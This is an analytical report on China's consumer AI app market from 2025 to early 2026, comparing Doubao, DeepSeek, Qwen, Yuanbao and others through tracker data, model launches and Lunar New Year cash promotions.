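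Among users who relied mainly on Doubao in February but relied on it less in March, 83 percent used DeepSeek. Of the people who came to rely less on DeepSeek, 47 percent used Doubao and 33 percent used Yuanbao.

ByteDance had spent well over a year building Doubao's lead, and DeepSeek overtook it 17 days after releasing an app. 李 concludes from DeepSeek's success that AI technology is still changing so fast that one start-up's breakthrough can destroy its competitors' commercial efforts. The speed of DeepSeek's rise supports this, but the same study's figures for Doubao don't show that kind of damage. Most potential users had yet to choose an AI app, so a newcomer could overtake Doubao without taking many of its users, and a large lead gave ByteDance little protection against falling to second place.

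### DeepSeek's lead shrinks

DeepSeek's lead over Doubao narrowed in the second quarter of 2025. DeepSeek averaged 170 million monthly users, 9 percent fewer than in the first quarter, according to QuestMobile data in Tech Edition's *DeepSeek sees sharp decline in chatbot downloads* (2025). That implies about 187 million in the first quarter, the app's high point for the year. Doubao's total rose by 30 percent to 130 million.

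Downloads changed faster than monthly users. DeepSeek's downloads fell from about 81.1 million a month in the first quarter to 22.6 million in the second, while Doubao's rose to 29.8 million. That quarter, Doubao had more new downloads than DeepSeek but still had fewer monthly users.

Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* makes the decline sound much worse. The research firm SemiAnalysis produced that figure, and had put the rate at 7.2 percent at the start of the year. The 3 percent figure can't be the app's share of Chinese AI users, since QuestMobile still counted more DeepSeek users than Doubao users that spring.

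DeepSeek gave people few new reasons to return. It had planned to release R1's successor, R2, in May but postponed it, reportedly because American export restrictions had made Nvidia's chips harder to get. By then its rivals also offered reasoning, using either DeepSeek's model or their own. Fang had told 宋 in February that once the novelty wore off, the contest would depend on how well companies ran their products and kept their users.

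It is less clear where DeepSeek's former users went. Chow cites QuestMobile data showing that almost 40 percent of the people who left in May switched to Doubao. Tech Edition, also citing QuestMobile, reports that 59 percent moved to Baidu's Ernie Bot in June. Both figures may be true, because one person can take up several apps. The Baidu figure also seems to include the chatbot inside Baidu's search app, which many of these people probably already used.

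QuestMobile's August figures and month-on-month changes imply that DeepSeek had about 149 million monthly users in July and Doubao about 147 million. That gap of 2 million, down from around 80 million in February, is too small to say with any confidence which app was ahead. In August Doubao moved clearly into first place.

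## August to December 2025: Doubao regains first place

In August 2025 Doubao had 157 million monthly users and DeepSeek had 143 million, according to QuestMobile data cited by Chow. The two apps had been almost level in July. The table shows QuestMobile's count through the year. The first-quarter and July figures are calculated from growth rates QuestMobile gave for later periods.

| Period in 2025 | Doubao, monthly users | DeepSeek, monthly users |
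|---|---|---|
| First quarter, average | about 100 million | about 187 million |
| Second quarter, average | 130 million | 170 million |
| July | about 147 million | about 149 million |
| August | 157 million | 143 million |
| September | 172 million | 145 million |

Doubao led DeepSeek by about 10 percent in August and 19 percent in September. Between the first quarter and September, Doubao gained about 72 million monthly users and DeepSeek lost about 42 million. Both changes were necessary for Doubao to lead, since it would still have been second in September if it had stayed at 100 million users or if DeepSeek had kept its 187 million.

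AICPB found that visits to DeepSeek's website fell by an average of 9.6 percent a month from March, according to tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Chatbot Downloads Plunge as AI Apps for Work and Study Surge* (2025), so users were not simply moving there from the app. Three months of decline at that rate would have reduced the site's traffic by about a quarter.

Doubao grew while most standalone AI apps, including DeepSeek, shrank. Parameter reports that nearly 60 percent of AI-native apps lost users in the third quarter, although the number of people using any kind of mobile AI rose from 680 million in June to 729 million in September. Part of Doubao's September increase may have been seasonal, since Chinese schools and universities go back that month and DeepSeek also gained about 2 million users.

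### Did DeepSeek's users move to Doubao?

Chow, who writes for the South China Morning Post, reports that almost 40 percent of the users who left DeepSeek in May went to Doubao. This figure is most of the evidence that people left DeepSeek for Doubao. Tech Edition reports that 59 percent of the same group went to Ernie Bot, but the two figures are not independent checks on each other, because tech360.tv credits the 59 percent to the South China Morning Post as well.

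QuestMobile probably counts someone as having "switched" if they stopped opening DeepSeek and opened Doubao the next month, even if they had used both all along. If each person had switched to only one app, QuestMobile's two groups would make up almost 99 percent of the people who left DeepSeek, and hardly anyone would have gone to Yuanbao or Kimi or given up on AI apps. That is hard to believe, because many of DeepSeek's casual users had stopped using AI apps altogether in iResearch's March data.

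On that reading, 40 percent is not a remarkable share. In September about 60 percent of AI-native app users used Doubao, based on QuestMobile's totals of 172 million for Doubao and 287 million for the category. Doubao's share was probably lower in June, but many of the people leaving DeepSeek would have had Doubao on their phones anyway. At least 30 million people used both apps in September, because the two apps' totals add up to 317 million, 30 million more than the category total.

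The percentages also can't be converted into numbers of people without knowing how many users left. The monthly totals are a better guide. From July to August, DeepSeek had a net loss of about 6 million users, while Doubao gained about 10 million. Even if all 6 million had moved to Doubao, they would account for only three-fifths of its growth. The next month, Doubao gained another 15 million while DeepSeek had no net loss. Some people surely switched apps, but most of Doubao's new users that autumn must have come from elsewhere.

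### Doubao inside Douyin

Many people in China come across Doubao without looking for it. Sacra's *Doubao Integrated Into Douyin Ecosystem* describes entry points in Douyin's direct messages and in sidebars next to its videos, which let people talk to the assistant without leaving Douyin. They still have to download the full app separately, but they can register with their Douyin account, as Doubao's first users could in August 2023.

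QuestMobile's figure of 157 million monthly users in August counts users of Doubao's standalone app and excludes people who talk to Doubao only inside Douyin. Sacra credits the Douyin integration with all 157 million and says it makes the chatbot a social media feature rather than a standalone product. Everyone counted had installed the app, though Douyin may well have introduced many people to Doubao.

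Other analysts put similar weight on Douyin. BestHub attributes Doubao's rapid growth to "internal traffic", meaning people sent from ByteDance's other apps, though the QuestMobile totals it quotes do not show where users came from. Caixin Global (2026) argues that Douyin brings Doubao more users, at lower cost, than rivals can attract. Counterpoint Research's *How ByteDance Cracked the Code for Consumer AI in China* makes the strongest claim, that the best distribution rather than the best technology wins in consumer AI.

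Tencent's experience does not easily fit such a general rule. Tencent promoted Yuanbao through WeChat, which has more users than Douyin, and had spent nearly 6 billion yuan ($840 million) on adverts for it by July, according to an AppGrowing estimate cited by KrASIA. Yuanbao briefly topped China's chart of free apps, yet it had only about 33 million monthly users in September. DeepSeek had become the country's largest AI app without a parent company's app to promote it.

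Doubao had less than a quarter as many users as Douyin in September, so most people who used Douyin did not use the Doubao app, however often they saw it. This also limits how far traffic from Douyin can explain Doubao's return to first place.

ByteDance's ownership of Douyin also can't by itself explain why Doubao fell behind and then recovered, because ByteDance owned Douyin both in January 2025, when DeepSeek overtook Doubao, and in August.

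Douyin probably mattered more once news coverage of DeepSeek had died down. That coverage had brought DeepSeek a huge audience within weeks, but DeepSeek had no large app where it could remind people that it existed or show them something new. ByteDance could do both every day on Douyin, though it still needed something new to show. This would fit the pattern of the year, in which DeepSeek rose quickly and then declined while Doubao grew steadily.

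### Calls, pictures and video

The live video calls that ByteDance added in May were one such novelty. Users can point their phone's camera at something and talk to Doubao about it. Chow counts the calls among the regular upgrades that he credits for the app's lead. The timing fits, since Doubao's monthly user total rose from an average of 130 million in the second quarter to about 147 million in July. But ByteDance also released other features in these months, and the monthly total does not show how many people made a call.

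ByteDance was also strong in images and video. Gordon (2025) writes in *China's ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S* that people usually rank language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or start-ups such as Moonshot as China's most powerful. Grace Shao, an analyst he interviewed, said that ByteDance's strength was instead in "image and visual stuff". She counted the video company Kuaishou, whose Kling service generates images and video, among its direct competitors, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba.

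This strength appeared in the Doubao app as two models, Seedream for images and Seedance for video. KrASIA reports that the models encouraged creative uses and that viral tools, such as a "three-frame collage" for photos, brought in millions of downloads a day.

The figure of 2 million downloads a day must describe short bursts, since QuestMobile's average for the second quarter works out to only about 1 million a day. A month at 2 million a day would have brought 60 million downloads, but the app's largest monthly gain in users between July and September was 15 million. Either the bursts were brief or many people who came to make a collage did not stay, and both are likely when a fashion for one kind of picture drives downloads.

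Even so, pictures promote an app better than written answers do, because people post them and others who see them may want to make their own. Many people would have posted them on Douyin, which ByteDance also owns, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the feature from the effect of distribution.

ByteDance's approach to product development may have helped it release such features early. Caixin Global describes a "product-first" strategy in which the company designs a product before the technology is fully ready and expects its models to catch up. Doubao began this way in 2023, when ByteDance called the chatbot immature. The strategy risks losing people who try a poor version, but it gave ByteDance a working app to which it could add image and video tools as they improved.

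### An assistant for ordinary users

Li Bangzhu, the founder of AICPB, told Chow that ByteDance thinks constantly about the practical problems people need to solve and the situations they will use the app in, rather than only improving its models. He said capable models were still the foundation. BestHub makes a similar point, comparing Doubao's ease of use to that of a utility such as water or electricity.

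This approach goes back to the ready-made characters in the first version of the app. Talking to a friendly character takes less skill than writing a good request, and it should especially suit children and older people who find typing slow. DeepSeek, by contrast, had attracted attention with its visible reasoning.

It is much harder to show that Doubao's friendly manner brought in users than to show that DeepSeek's decline helped Doubao reach first place. The manner changed little from month to month, so no jump in the figures can be traced to it. iResearch's data shows that heavy users were loyal to Doubao, but this is indirect evidence at best, because they may have liked its speed or features as much as its tone.

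QuestMobile's research director, Chen Yan, saw growing demand in the first half of 2025 for AI apps with specific uses in entertainment, office work and education, according to Tech Edition. In a joint report, QuestMobile and the newspaper National Business Daily declared that the phase of mere chatbots was over. Two office apps, Tencent's ima.copilot and 360 Wenku, gained monthly users fastest in the second quarter, with increases of 190 and 135 percent. Downloads of the general assistants DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Kimi all fell by more than half.

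Doubao doesn't fit this account easily. It was also a general assistant, yet its downloads rose by 9.5 percent in the same quarter and its user base grew. This may be because Doubao had become more than a chatbot. People could also use it to make pictures, search the web or ask about an object in front of the camera, so they had less reason to look for a specialised app.

ByteDance also had an app for schoolwork, Doubao Aixue. It and a competitor, Kuaidui AI, were the fifth and sixth most popular consumer AI apps in the second quarter. QuestMobile ranks Doubao Aixue separately, so Doubao's total excludes pupils who used only Doubao Aixue.

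QuestMobile's monthly totals do not break down Doubao's users by age or city size, but about 60 percent of all users of AI-native apps used Doubao in September, so its users as a group can't have been very different from AI app users in general. By QuestMobile's counts, only about one in seven or eight of China's internet users used the Doubao app in the autumn of 2025, so it could still grow a great deal by reaching people who had never installed an AI app.

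### 100 million daily users

On 24 December 2025 the Chinese technology news outlet 36Kr reported that Doubao had passed 100 million daily users. TechNode attributes the number to people familiar with ByteDance's internal data. KrASIA, which published 36Kr's story in English, says multiple sources confirmed it. The number was twice the 50 million target Liang had reportedly set in February.

Insiders had better data than any tracker, but they also had a reason to make the company look successful. Neither TechNode nor KrASIA specifies whether 100 million was an average or a one-day peak, or whether it included people using Doubao in a browser or on a computer.

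QuestMobile's figures make the number plausible. It counted 155 million weekly users for Doubao in December, nearly twice as many as for DeepSeek, according to KrASIA's *Doubao tops China’s AI app rankings* (2025). If both figures are right and cover the same users, about 65 percent of Doubao's weekly users opened it on a given day, and the average weekly user opened it between four and five days a week.

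Stickiness, the ratio of daily to monthly users, must have been no higher than the 65 percent ratio of daily to weekly users, because an app has at least as many users in a month as in a week. It would have been 58 percent with 172 million monthly users, as in September, and 40 percent with 250 million. Even 40 percent is far above the 16 percent of November 2024.

Some of this increase may come from dividing ByteDance's own daily count by a tracker's monthly estimate, especially if ByteDance counted use that QuestMobile left out. Still, the daily total was more than three times QuestMobile's early-March count, while monthly users had grown by only about 72 percent between the first quarter and September. The difference suggests that Doubao was becoming a habit for more of its users. KrASIA's sources also said that retention stayed strong throughout 2025, though they gave no percentage.

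### What "low cost" leaves out

An insider told 36Kr that Doubao had cost less to promote than any other ByteDance product of its size, but gave no amount. The claim probably covers only money that ByteDance spent on marketing. TechNode notes in the same report that Doubao benefited from "organic traffic" from Douyin and from Toutiao, ByteDance's news app.

ByteDance gives up advertising income for this exposure, even though no money changes hands, because Douyin's links to Doubao take up space and attention that ByteDance could have sold to advertisers. Leaving that income out of Doubao's promotion costs makes Doubao look cheaper to promote than a rival that has to buy the same space.

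The comparison with ByteDance's earlier products has a similar weakness, because a newer product should need less paid promotion than an older one even if people like it no better. Toutiao, launched after ByteDance's founding in 2012, was the company's first hit, so it had no large sister app to send it users. Douyin, launched in 2016, could draw users from Toutiao, and Doubao, launched in 2023, could draw them from both.

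Tencent's advertising for Yuanbao gives a rough idea of what a competitor might pay to attract users. If the 6 billion yuan it spent was the total from February to July, that comes to about 180 yuan for each of the 33 million people who used Yuanbao in September. KrASIA's wording could also mean that Tencent spent this much in July alone, which would make the total higher. ByteDance had spent only about 10 yuan for each monthly user it gained in late 2024. Errors in the user counts can't explain a gap this large, but it may overstate the real difference in cost. Tencent placed many of Yuanbao's adverts in its own products, and AppGrowing's estimate may include the price of ad space that Tencent got for free.

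Even so, the insider's claim is probably true in the narrow sense that ByteDance paid outsiders relatively little to promote Doubao. The app's 100 million daily users are also some evidence that people found it useful, since free exposure on Douyin would not have produced that many if most people had tried the app and left.

Besides promotion, ByteDance had to pay for computing. Each answer from Doubao requires new computation, whereas ByteDance can store a Douyin video once and show it to millions of people. More frequent use therefore makes Doubao more expensive to run. The number of tokens the Doubao models processed each day rose from 12.7 trillion in March to more than 30 trillion in September, according to Gordon, and to more than 50 trillion by the time of TechNode's report. These totals include work for other companies, which pay for it.

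The Doubao app was free to use. Some people at ByteDance told 36Kr that it was unclear how the app would make money and warned that the cost of serving so many users could reduce the company's profit margins. ByteDance was already testing AI-assisted shopping on Douyin, which might eventually bring in some revenue. But it had little room to cut spending on the free service, because Alibaba had relaunched Qwen and was promoting it aggressively by the end of the year.

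## The market when Doubao 2.0 launched, February 2026

ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 on Saturday, 14 February 2026, two days before the Spring Festival Gala, the Lunar New Year's Eve television show that Doubao was partnering with. DeepSeek's sudden rise during the previous year's holiday had caught both ByteDance and Alibaba off guard, and many people expected another DeepSeek model. Baptista (2026), in *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'*, suggests that ByteDance wanted to release its model before DeepSeek this time.

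On 12 February, shortly before launching Doubao 2.0, ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a video model that went viral on Chinese social media and drew praise from Elon Musk. Alibaba followed Doubao 2.0 within days with its new model, Qwen3.5, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Both companies promoted their language models as suited to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps rather than only answering questions.

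### What ByteDance released

Doubao 2.0 is a family of models. Pro is for long reasoning and complicated tasks, Lite trades some quality for speed, Mini can handle very large numbers of requests at once, and Code is for programming.

ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) explains why agents were difficult to build. Language models could solve hard competition problems but still struggled to produce a well-designed, working mini-app in one attempt. ByteDance said this was because real jobs take longer and have more stages than test questions, and often depend on specialist knowledge that is rare in the text models learn from. It said Doubao 2.0 had more of this specialist knowledge and was better at following long instructions with many conditions. In one example, the model planned a laboratory study of proteins in the cell, from the genetic engineering to the controls for contamination.

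ByteDance also said that Pro was on a par with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in science. The test results in ByteDance's *Seed2.0* support this. Of the eight tests listed under science, Pro beat GPT-5.2 in four and Gemini 3 Pro in four. Results in other areas were less even:

| Test | What it measures | Doubao 2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-text | Very hard expert questions, with web search | 54.2 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
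| MathVision | Maths problems that include pictures | 88.8 | 86.8 | 86.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 76.5 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Building a whole program from a description | 27.9 | 49.3 | 34.2 |
| FactScore | Accuracy of facts in long answers | 71.2 | 91.9 | 92.6 |

Pro was strongest at searching and understanding images. It was well behind both American models at building complete programs, and ByteDance acknowledged that it still trailed the best models on some difficult tests. The low FactScore result is probably the most important weakness for a consumer assistant, since people who ask Doubao about an illness or a train ticket need correct facts more than competition mathematics.

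Doubao 2.0 was much cheaper than comparable models, but not always by as much as ByteDance claimed. TechNode's *ByteDance releases Doubao-Seed-2.0, positions Pro model against GPT 5.2* (2026) repeats the company's statement that its token prices were about a tenth of those of comparable models. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models*, Pro cost $0.47 per million input tokens and $2.37 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost more than ten times as much. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the two models to which ByteDance compared Doubao 2.0's performance. GPT-5.2 cost about four times as much as Pro for input and six times as much for output, and Gemini 3 Pro's lowest prices were four to five times as high as Pro's.

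### What users of the app received

These prices applied to companies buying access through Volcano Engine. People using the Doubao app paid nothing and received only part of the release. Pro was available in the app, the desktop program and the website, but users had to select "Expert" mode to use it, according to *字节跳动发布豆包大模型2.0,主打真实世界复杂任务执行力* (心月, 2026). The Code model was available in TRAE, ByteDance's tool for programmers.

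ByteDance did not specify in its launch post which model answered questions outside the app's Expert mode. Someone who used Doubao on 14 February without choosing that mode may have noticed no difference. The release was an upgrade mainly for people who chose Expert mode, though Baptista describes it as an upgrade of China's most widely used AI app.

Cost may be one reason for this restriction. At the prices 心月 reports, 3.2 yuan per million input tokens and 16 yuan per million output tokens, a short exchange of 500 tokens each way costs about 0.01 yuan. A multi-step task in which the model generates 50,000 tokens costs 0.8 yuan, roughly 80 times as much. ByteDance presumably pays less than its customers do, but the ratio should be similar. With a reported 100 million people using the free app every day, ByteDance had good reason not to run its most expensive model for every question.

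### The ranking that launch-day reports cited

Reports of the launch gave Doubao 155 million weekly users. The number comes from a QuestMobile report on AI apps in the second half of 2025, which the firm published on 23 December, according to GMT8 Press' *In the domestic market, AI large models "dig powder" to reach the top four* (2025). QuestMobile ranked AI-native apps for the week of 8 to 14 December:

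| App | Owner | Weekly users | Doubao's total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 155 million | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 81.56 million | 1.9 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 20.84 million | 7.4 |
| Ant Afu (also called AQ) | Ant Group | 10.25 million | 15 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 8.72 million | 18 |
| Doubao Aixue | ByteDance | 7.22 million | 21 |

Doubao had 1.9 times as many users as DeepSeek. It also had more users than the next five apps combined, even though their total of about 129 million counts some people more than once.

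In September, Doubao had only 1.2 times as many monthly users as DeepSeek. Part of the change since then was real growth. Particle.news' *Alibaba’s Qwen Tops Global AI App Growth in November*, citing the tracker AICPB, reports that Doubao gained 5.33 percent in November while DeepSeek lost 3.72 percent. Even three months at that pace would have raised the ratio only to about 1.55. The rest probably comes from the switch to a weekly count, which favours Doubao because people use it more often than DeepSeek.

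The weekly ranking was exactly two months old when ByteDance released Doubao 2.0. It predated the holiday campaigns and was most out of date for Qwen, whose daily use jumped in early February when Alibaba gave away food and drink through the app. QuestMobile still ranked Doubao first at that point, so the launch-day reports were right about the leader, but DeepSeek was no longer the obvious challenger.

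Apple's download chart was more current but narrower in scope. On 14 February, Doubao ranked third among free iPhone apps in China, behind Alibaba's assistant and Ant Afu, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026). This is compatible with Doubao having by far the most users, because an app that most interested people already have attracts fewer new downloads than one offering free drinks.

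Reports from these weeks also differ on Doubao's monthly users. Asia Society put the total at about 163 million in early February, while the Reuters report on LexisNexis described the user base as "approaching 200 million". The higher figure fits QuestMobile's weekly count better, because the lower one would mean that 95 percent of Doubao's monthly users opened it in a single December week. The lower figure is close to AICPB's count of 167.91 million for November, so it may come from a tracker other than QuestMobile.

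### Rivals with strong models

DeepSeek's main strength was still its technical reputation. A year after R1, the prospect of another DeepSeek model influenced when larger companies released theirs. Asia Society reported that DeepSeek planned to release a model at about the same time as ByteDance and Alibaba. But DeepSeek did not release V4 until 24 April, so ByteDance did not have to compete with it over the holiday.

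DeepSeek's weakness was that it did little to bring people back between releases. It advertised little and had no other large app. Even so, in December it had almost four times as many weekly users as Yuanbao, on which Tencent had spent billions of yuan. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), a Beijing News article that uses data from the tracker Xsignal, describes DeepSeek as having a stable user base but limited momentum for growth.

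Kimi had a similar weakness and far fewer users. Its owner, Moonshot AI, released a well-regarded new model, K2.5, shortly before the holiday, but Kimi had not been among QuestMobile's top six apps in December, which means it had fewer than 7.22 million weekly users then. In early November, GMT8 Press (2025) described Ant's AQ as only the fifth AI-native app with more than 10 million monthly users, and Kimi was not one of the other four. That suggests a steep fall from the roughly 22 million monthly users QuestMobile had counted a year earlier, when Moonshot was advertising heavily.

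Moonshot also had less computing power than the big companies. When demand rose after it released its K3 model in July 2026, it restricted some consumer services to keep capacity for paying customers, according to 杜 and 罗.

### Rivals with large audiences

Tencent could promote Yuanbao in WeChat, which nearly everyone in China with a smartphone uses. This gave Yuanbao an unusual advantage for features that people share, such as the cash gifts Chinese families send one another at the New Year. But Yuanbao's 20.84 million weekly users were a tiny share of WeChat's audience, and Tencent had not yet given most WeChat users a reason to install a second app. Yuanbao also competed with WeChat's own AI features, which had about five times as many monthly users in September.

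Baidu's Ernie chatbot had led the Chinese market in 2023, but by early 2026 Baidu was concentrating its holiday promotion on the assistant inside its search app, according to Asia Society. Baidu could reach hundreds of millions of people this way without asking them to download anything, but it had given up much of its presence among standalone apps.

Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment service Alipay, built Ant Afu specifically for health questions. GMT8 Press reported that the app passed 10 million monthly users four months after its launch and was growing by 83.4 percent a month, compared with an industry average of 13.5 percent. By mid-December it had more than 10 million weekly users. Its focus on health gives people a reason to install it even if they already have Doubao, but also limits how often healthy people need it.

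Besides Qwen and its connection to Ant Afu, Alibaba owned Quark, an app for searching, studying and working with files. Quark is missing from QuestMobile's top six, presumably because the firm did not class it as AI-native. This was a large omission, since 杜 and 罗 report that Xsignal counted around 200 million monthly users for Quark by June 2026. Alibaba's weakness was that its users were spread over several products, and until November 2025 none of them was a well-known general assistant.

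### Alibaba relaunches Qwen

Alibaba had offered a chatbot since 2023, but its app, Tongyi, had only 3.06 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025, according to DoNews' *月活从306万到1.58亿*. Alibaba also used similar names for a chatbot, an image generator and a transcription service, and DoNews argues that people could not tell whether Tongyi was an assistant or a cloud product. Analysts told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba Turns Qwen From Chatbot to AI Task Performer Across Its Ecosystem*, that Alibaba's models were influential but that the company lacked a "super entry point" for consumers, an app they would open first for many different needs.

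On 14 November 2025 Alibaba renamed the app Qianwen, or Qwen in English, and moved its version number from 3.60.0 to 5.0.0. The public test began three days later. Alibaba (2025) announced that people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times in the first week and that it had reached the top three free apps in Apple's Chinese store. By 10 December, 23 days into the test, Qwen had passed 30 million monthly users, according to Deep News' *Qianwen Surpasses 30 Million MAUs, Launches Four New Features Including AI PPT* (2025). That day Alibaba added tools for making presentations, writing, storing documents and explaining schoolwork. It also set up a separate business group for Qwen's consumer products in December.

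Alibaba's Qwen, which Deep News calls the world's fastest-growing AI app, already had users before it was renamed. Webull's *Alibaba's New AI App Qwen Becomes One Of Fastest-Growing Globally* reports AICPB's count of 18.34 million monthly users for November, up 149 percent, which implies about 7.4 million in October under the old name.

Internet Info Agency (2026) reported on 14 January that Qwen had passed 100 million monthly users, with especially fast growth among students and office workers. It added that some competing platforms, which it did not name, had restricted traffic to Qwen. A day later Alibaba (2026) confirmed the figure and connected Qwen to its main services: the shopping site Taobao, its rapid-delivery service, Alipay, the travel agency Fliggy and the map app Amap.

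At the launch event, Alibaba vice president Wu Jia asked Qwen to order 40 cups of bubble tea. The app placed the order, applied the discounts and paid, all within the conversation. In a test by the newspaper Yicai, a reporter linked a Taobao account and asked for a coffee. Qwen suggested a delivery address and an Americano from the chain Luckin, and the reporter could then press "Choose it" and pay through Alipay.

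ByteDance could not easily copy this, because Alibaba already owned the marketplace, the delivery service and the payment service. In the first version, people could pay inside the conversation only for rapid deliveries, and had to finish other purchases in Taobao. A "Task Assistant" that could telephone restaurants was open only to invited users. Alibaba planned to let other companies' apps connect after the New Year, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Integrates AI Chatbot With Taobao, Alipay* (2026). Chen and Zhang also report analysts' warnings about privacy and data security, since an assistant that pays for things needs more personal information than one that only talks.

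Most of these services opened for public testing only after Qwen had reached 100 million users, so they could not have been the reason it grew that large. They became important in February, when Alibaba used them for its giveaway.

### How 8.72 million and 100 million fit together

QuestMobile counted 8.72 million weekly users for Qwen in mid-December, days after Alibaba's count passed 30 million monthly users and a month before it passed 100 million. The two companies' counts differ in period, coverage and date, so they need not contradict each other. For comparison, KrASIA's *Alibaba's Qwen app hits 40 million users* (2025) gives Xsignal's figures for the app's first 30 days, and 杜 and 罗 give Xsignal's total for January.

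| Who counted | When | Qwen users | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICPB | November 2025 | 18.34 million a month | App |
| Alibaba | 10 December | over 30 million a month | App, website and desktop program |
| QuestMobile | 8 to 14 December | 8.72 million a week | App |
| Xsignal | Mid-December | 40 million a month, 19 million a week | Probably app and website |
| Alibaba | Mid-January 2026 | over 100 million a month | Not specified |
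| Xsignal | January | 72 million a month | Probably app and website |

The December figures are easier to reconcile. By Xsignal's count, Qwen had 2.1 times as many users in a month as in a week. A large difference is normal for a new app. If the same ratio applied to QuestMobile's data, 8.72 million weekly users would mean about 18 million monthly users of the app. People using Qwen in a browser or on a computer could account for most of the difference between that estimate and Alibaba's figure of 30 million.

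The trackers still disagree. Xsignal's weekly count of 19 million is more than twice QuestMobile's weekly count of 8.72 million from about the same time. If Xsignal included the website, as it did in its later totals for Doubao, that would explain some of the difference.

Alibaba's figure of 100 million Qwen users is harder to support. Its total more than tripled in about five weeks, a net gain of around 2 million users a day. Xsignal also found rapid growth over the holiday-free weeks of December and January, but its total rose by only 80 percent and ended 28 percent below Alibaba's. Alibaba did not explain how it counted users, but in a later results statement Alibaba Cloud gave Qwen's February users "across all platforms", which suggests a broad definition.

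Baptista reports that, according to QuestMobile, Qwen had about 7 million daily users before Alibaba's February giveaway. Alibaba's total of 100 million monthly users could also be right, but the average user would then have opened Qwen on only about two days a month. That would mean many people had tried the app but few used it regularly.

Comparing Qwen's 100 million directly with Doubao's figures, as several reports did, was therefore misleading. Caixin, for instance, gave it alongside QuestMobile's September totals of 172 million for Doubao and 145 million for DeepSeek, which made Qwen look like a close third. This set a company's count, probably covering several platforms, against a tracker's count of app users from four months earlier. In the only weekly ranking that measured all three apps the same way, Doubao had 18 times as many users as Qwen. The true ratio in mid-January must have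 been much lower, since Qwen was growing fast, but it was probably well above the 1.7 that the monthly figures imply.

### Did the new model bring Doubao more users?

There is no good way to measure how many people Doubao 2.0 attracted, because the gala followed only two days later. A monthly total for February combines the effects of both. QuestMobile's December week ran from Monday to Sunday. On that calendar, the model came out on the Saturday of one week and the gala fell on the Monday of the next, so comparing the two weeks would mostly measure the gala. Daily counts for the launch weekend would be cleaner, but hundreds of millions of people were then travelling home or already with their families, Alibaba's giveaway had changed the market, and Seedance 2.0 was still attracting attention to ByteDance.

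The available evidence suggests that the launch had a small effect. Doubao ranked third in Apple's chart on the day of the release, so the new model did not attract enough downloads to overtake rivals that were running promotions. New users also had to find and select Expert mode before they could use Pro. Many of the improvements ByteDance advertised, such as cheaper tokens and better handling of complex documents, were aimed at companies. The comparison with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro would have meant little to most people in mainland China, where neither OpenAI nor Google offered its chatbot.

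Doubao 1.5 Pro, which ByteDance released in January 2025, did little for the app's growth. R1 brought DeepSeek many new users that same month, which is the best argument that a new model can make an app grow. But reasoning models were new to most people then, and by February 2026 Doubao and its main competitors had offered them for almost a year.

DeepSeek's next big release is a better test of whether a new model alone brings lasting growth, because it did not coincide with a national holiday giveaway. 杜 and 罗 report that DeepSeek's monthly total reached its highest point of the half-year in April 2026, when V4 came out, and then returned to about 160 million in May and June. V4 was available for only the last week of April, so it may not have caused all of that increase. If V4 did not bring lasting growth to the company best known for its models, Doubao 2.0 probably did not do so by itself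 either.

The model could still have helped ByteDance keep people who came for other reasons. Someone who installed Doubao for the gala might have stayed because it read a photographed worksheet correctly or planned a trip well. Cheaper models would also make it easier to serve holiday users for free, if ByteDance's costs fell along with its prices. Testing whether the model helped keep users would require comparing how long new users stayed with and without trying Expert mode. Even then, those who tried it may have been keener from the start.

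## The Lunar New Year campaigns of February 2026

The holiday promotions changed the user counts far more than Doubao 2.0 did. Between late January and early March 2026, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance gave away cash, vouchers and prizes through their AI assistants. Morgan Stanley estimated that they spent more than 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) in total, according to Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026).

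To get people to try new apps, internet companies have long copied the New Year custom of giving cash in red envelopes. In the best-known success, digital red envelopes helped Tencent's payment service, WeChat Pay, sweep the market 11 years earlier. *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"* (Huang, 2026) reported that Tencent's chief executive, Ma Huateng, told employees he hoped Yuanbao could do the same.

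The comparison has a weakness, because people who received money through WeChat Pay were already using a payment service, while people could collect money from Yuanbao without learning what an AI assistant was useful for.

### Baidu and Tencent give away cash

Baidu started first. From 26 January to 12 March, it gave away 500 million yuan in cash through its search app and its separate Ernie app. The largest prize was 10,000 yuan. To get a share, users had to try features such as identifying objects in photos or generating videos, according to Diandian Data's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026), whose title mistranslates "Doubao" as "tofu buns".

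Baidu said on 10 February that its Ernie assistant's monthly users had quadrupled since the promotion began, according to Caixin's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). QuestMobile's data shows hardly any effect on the standalone Ernie app, which peaked at 826,000 daily users. Both accounts could be right, because the assistant is also part of Baidu's search app. But QuestMobile found that the search app was losing users week by week, so the promotion probably introduced the assistant to people who already used Baidu.

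Tencent followed on 1 February with a 1 billion yuan giveaway. Yuanbao users could draw for cash every day and earn extra draws by completing tasks, such as making a picture with AI. They also got a draw for each friend who claimed a red envelope through their link. Yuanbao replaced Doubao at the top of Apple's free app chart in China that day and stayed there for five days.

The reward for sharing soon led people to post links in family chats and residents' groups, and some members left in annoyance. WeChat's rules forbid outside links that reward people for sharing them. In an internal letter that became public on 2 February, Tencent staff argued that Yuanbao's campaign was different because anyone could collect a basic red envelope without doing a task.

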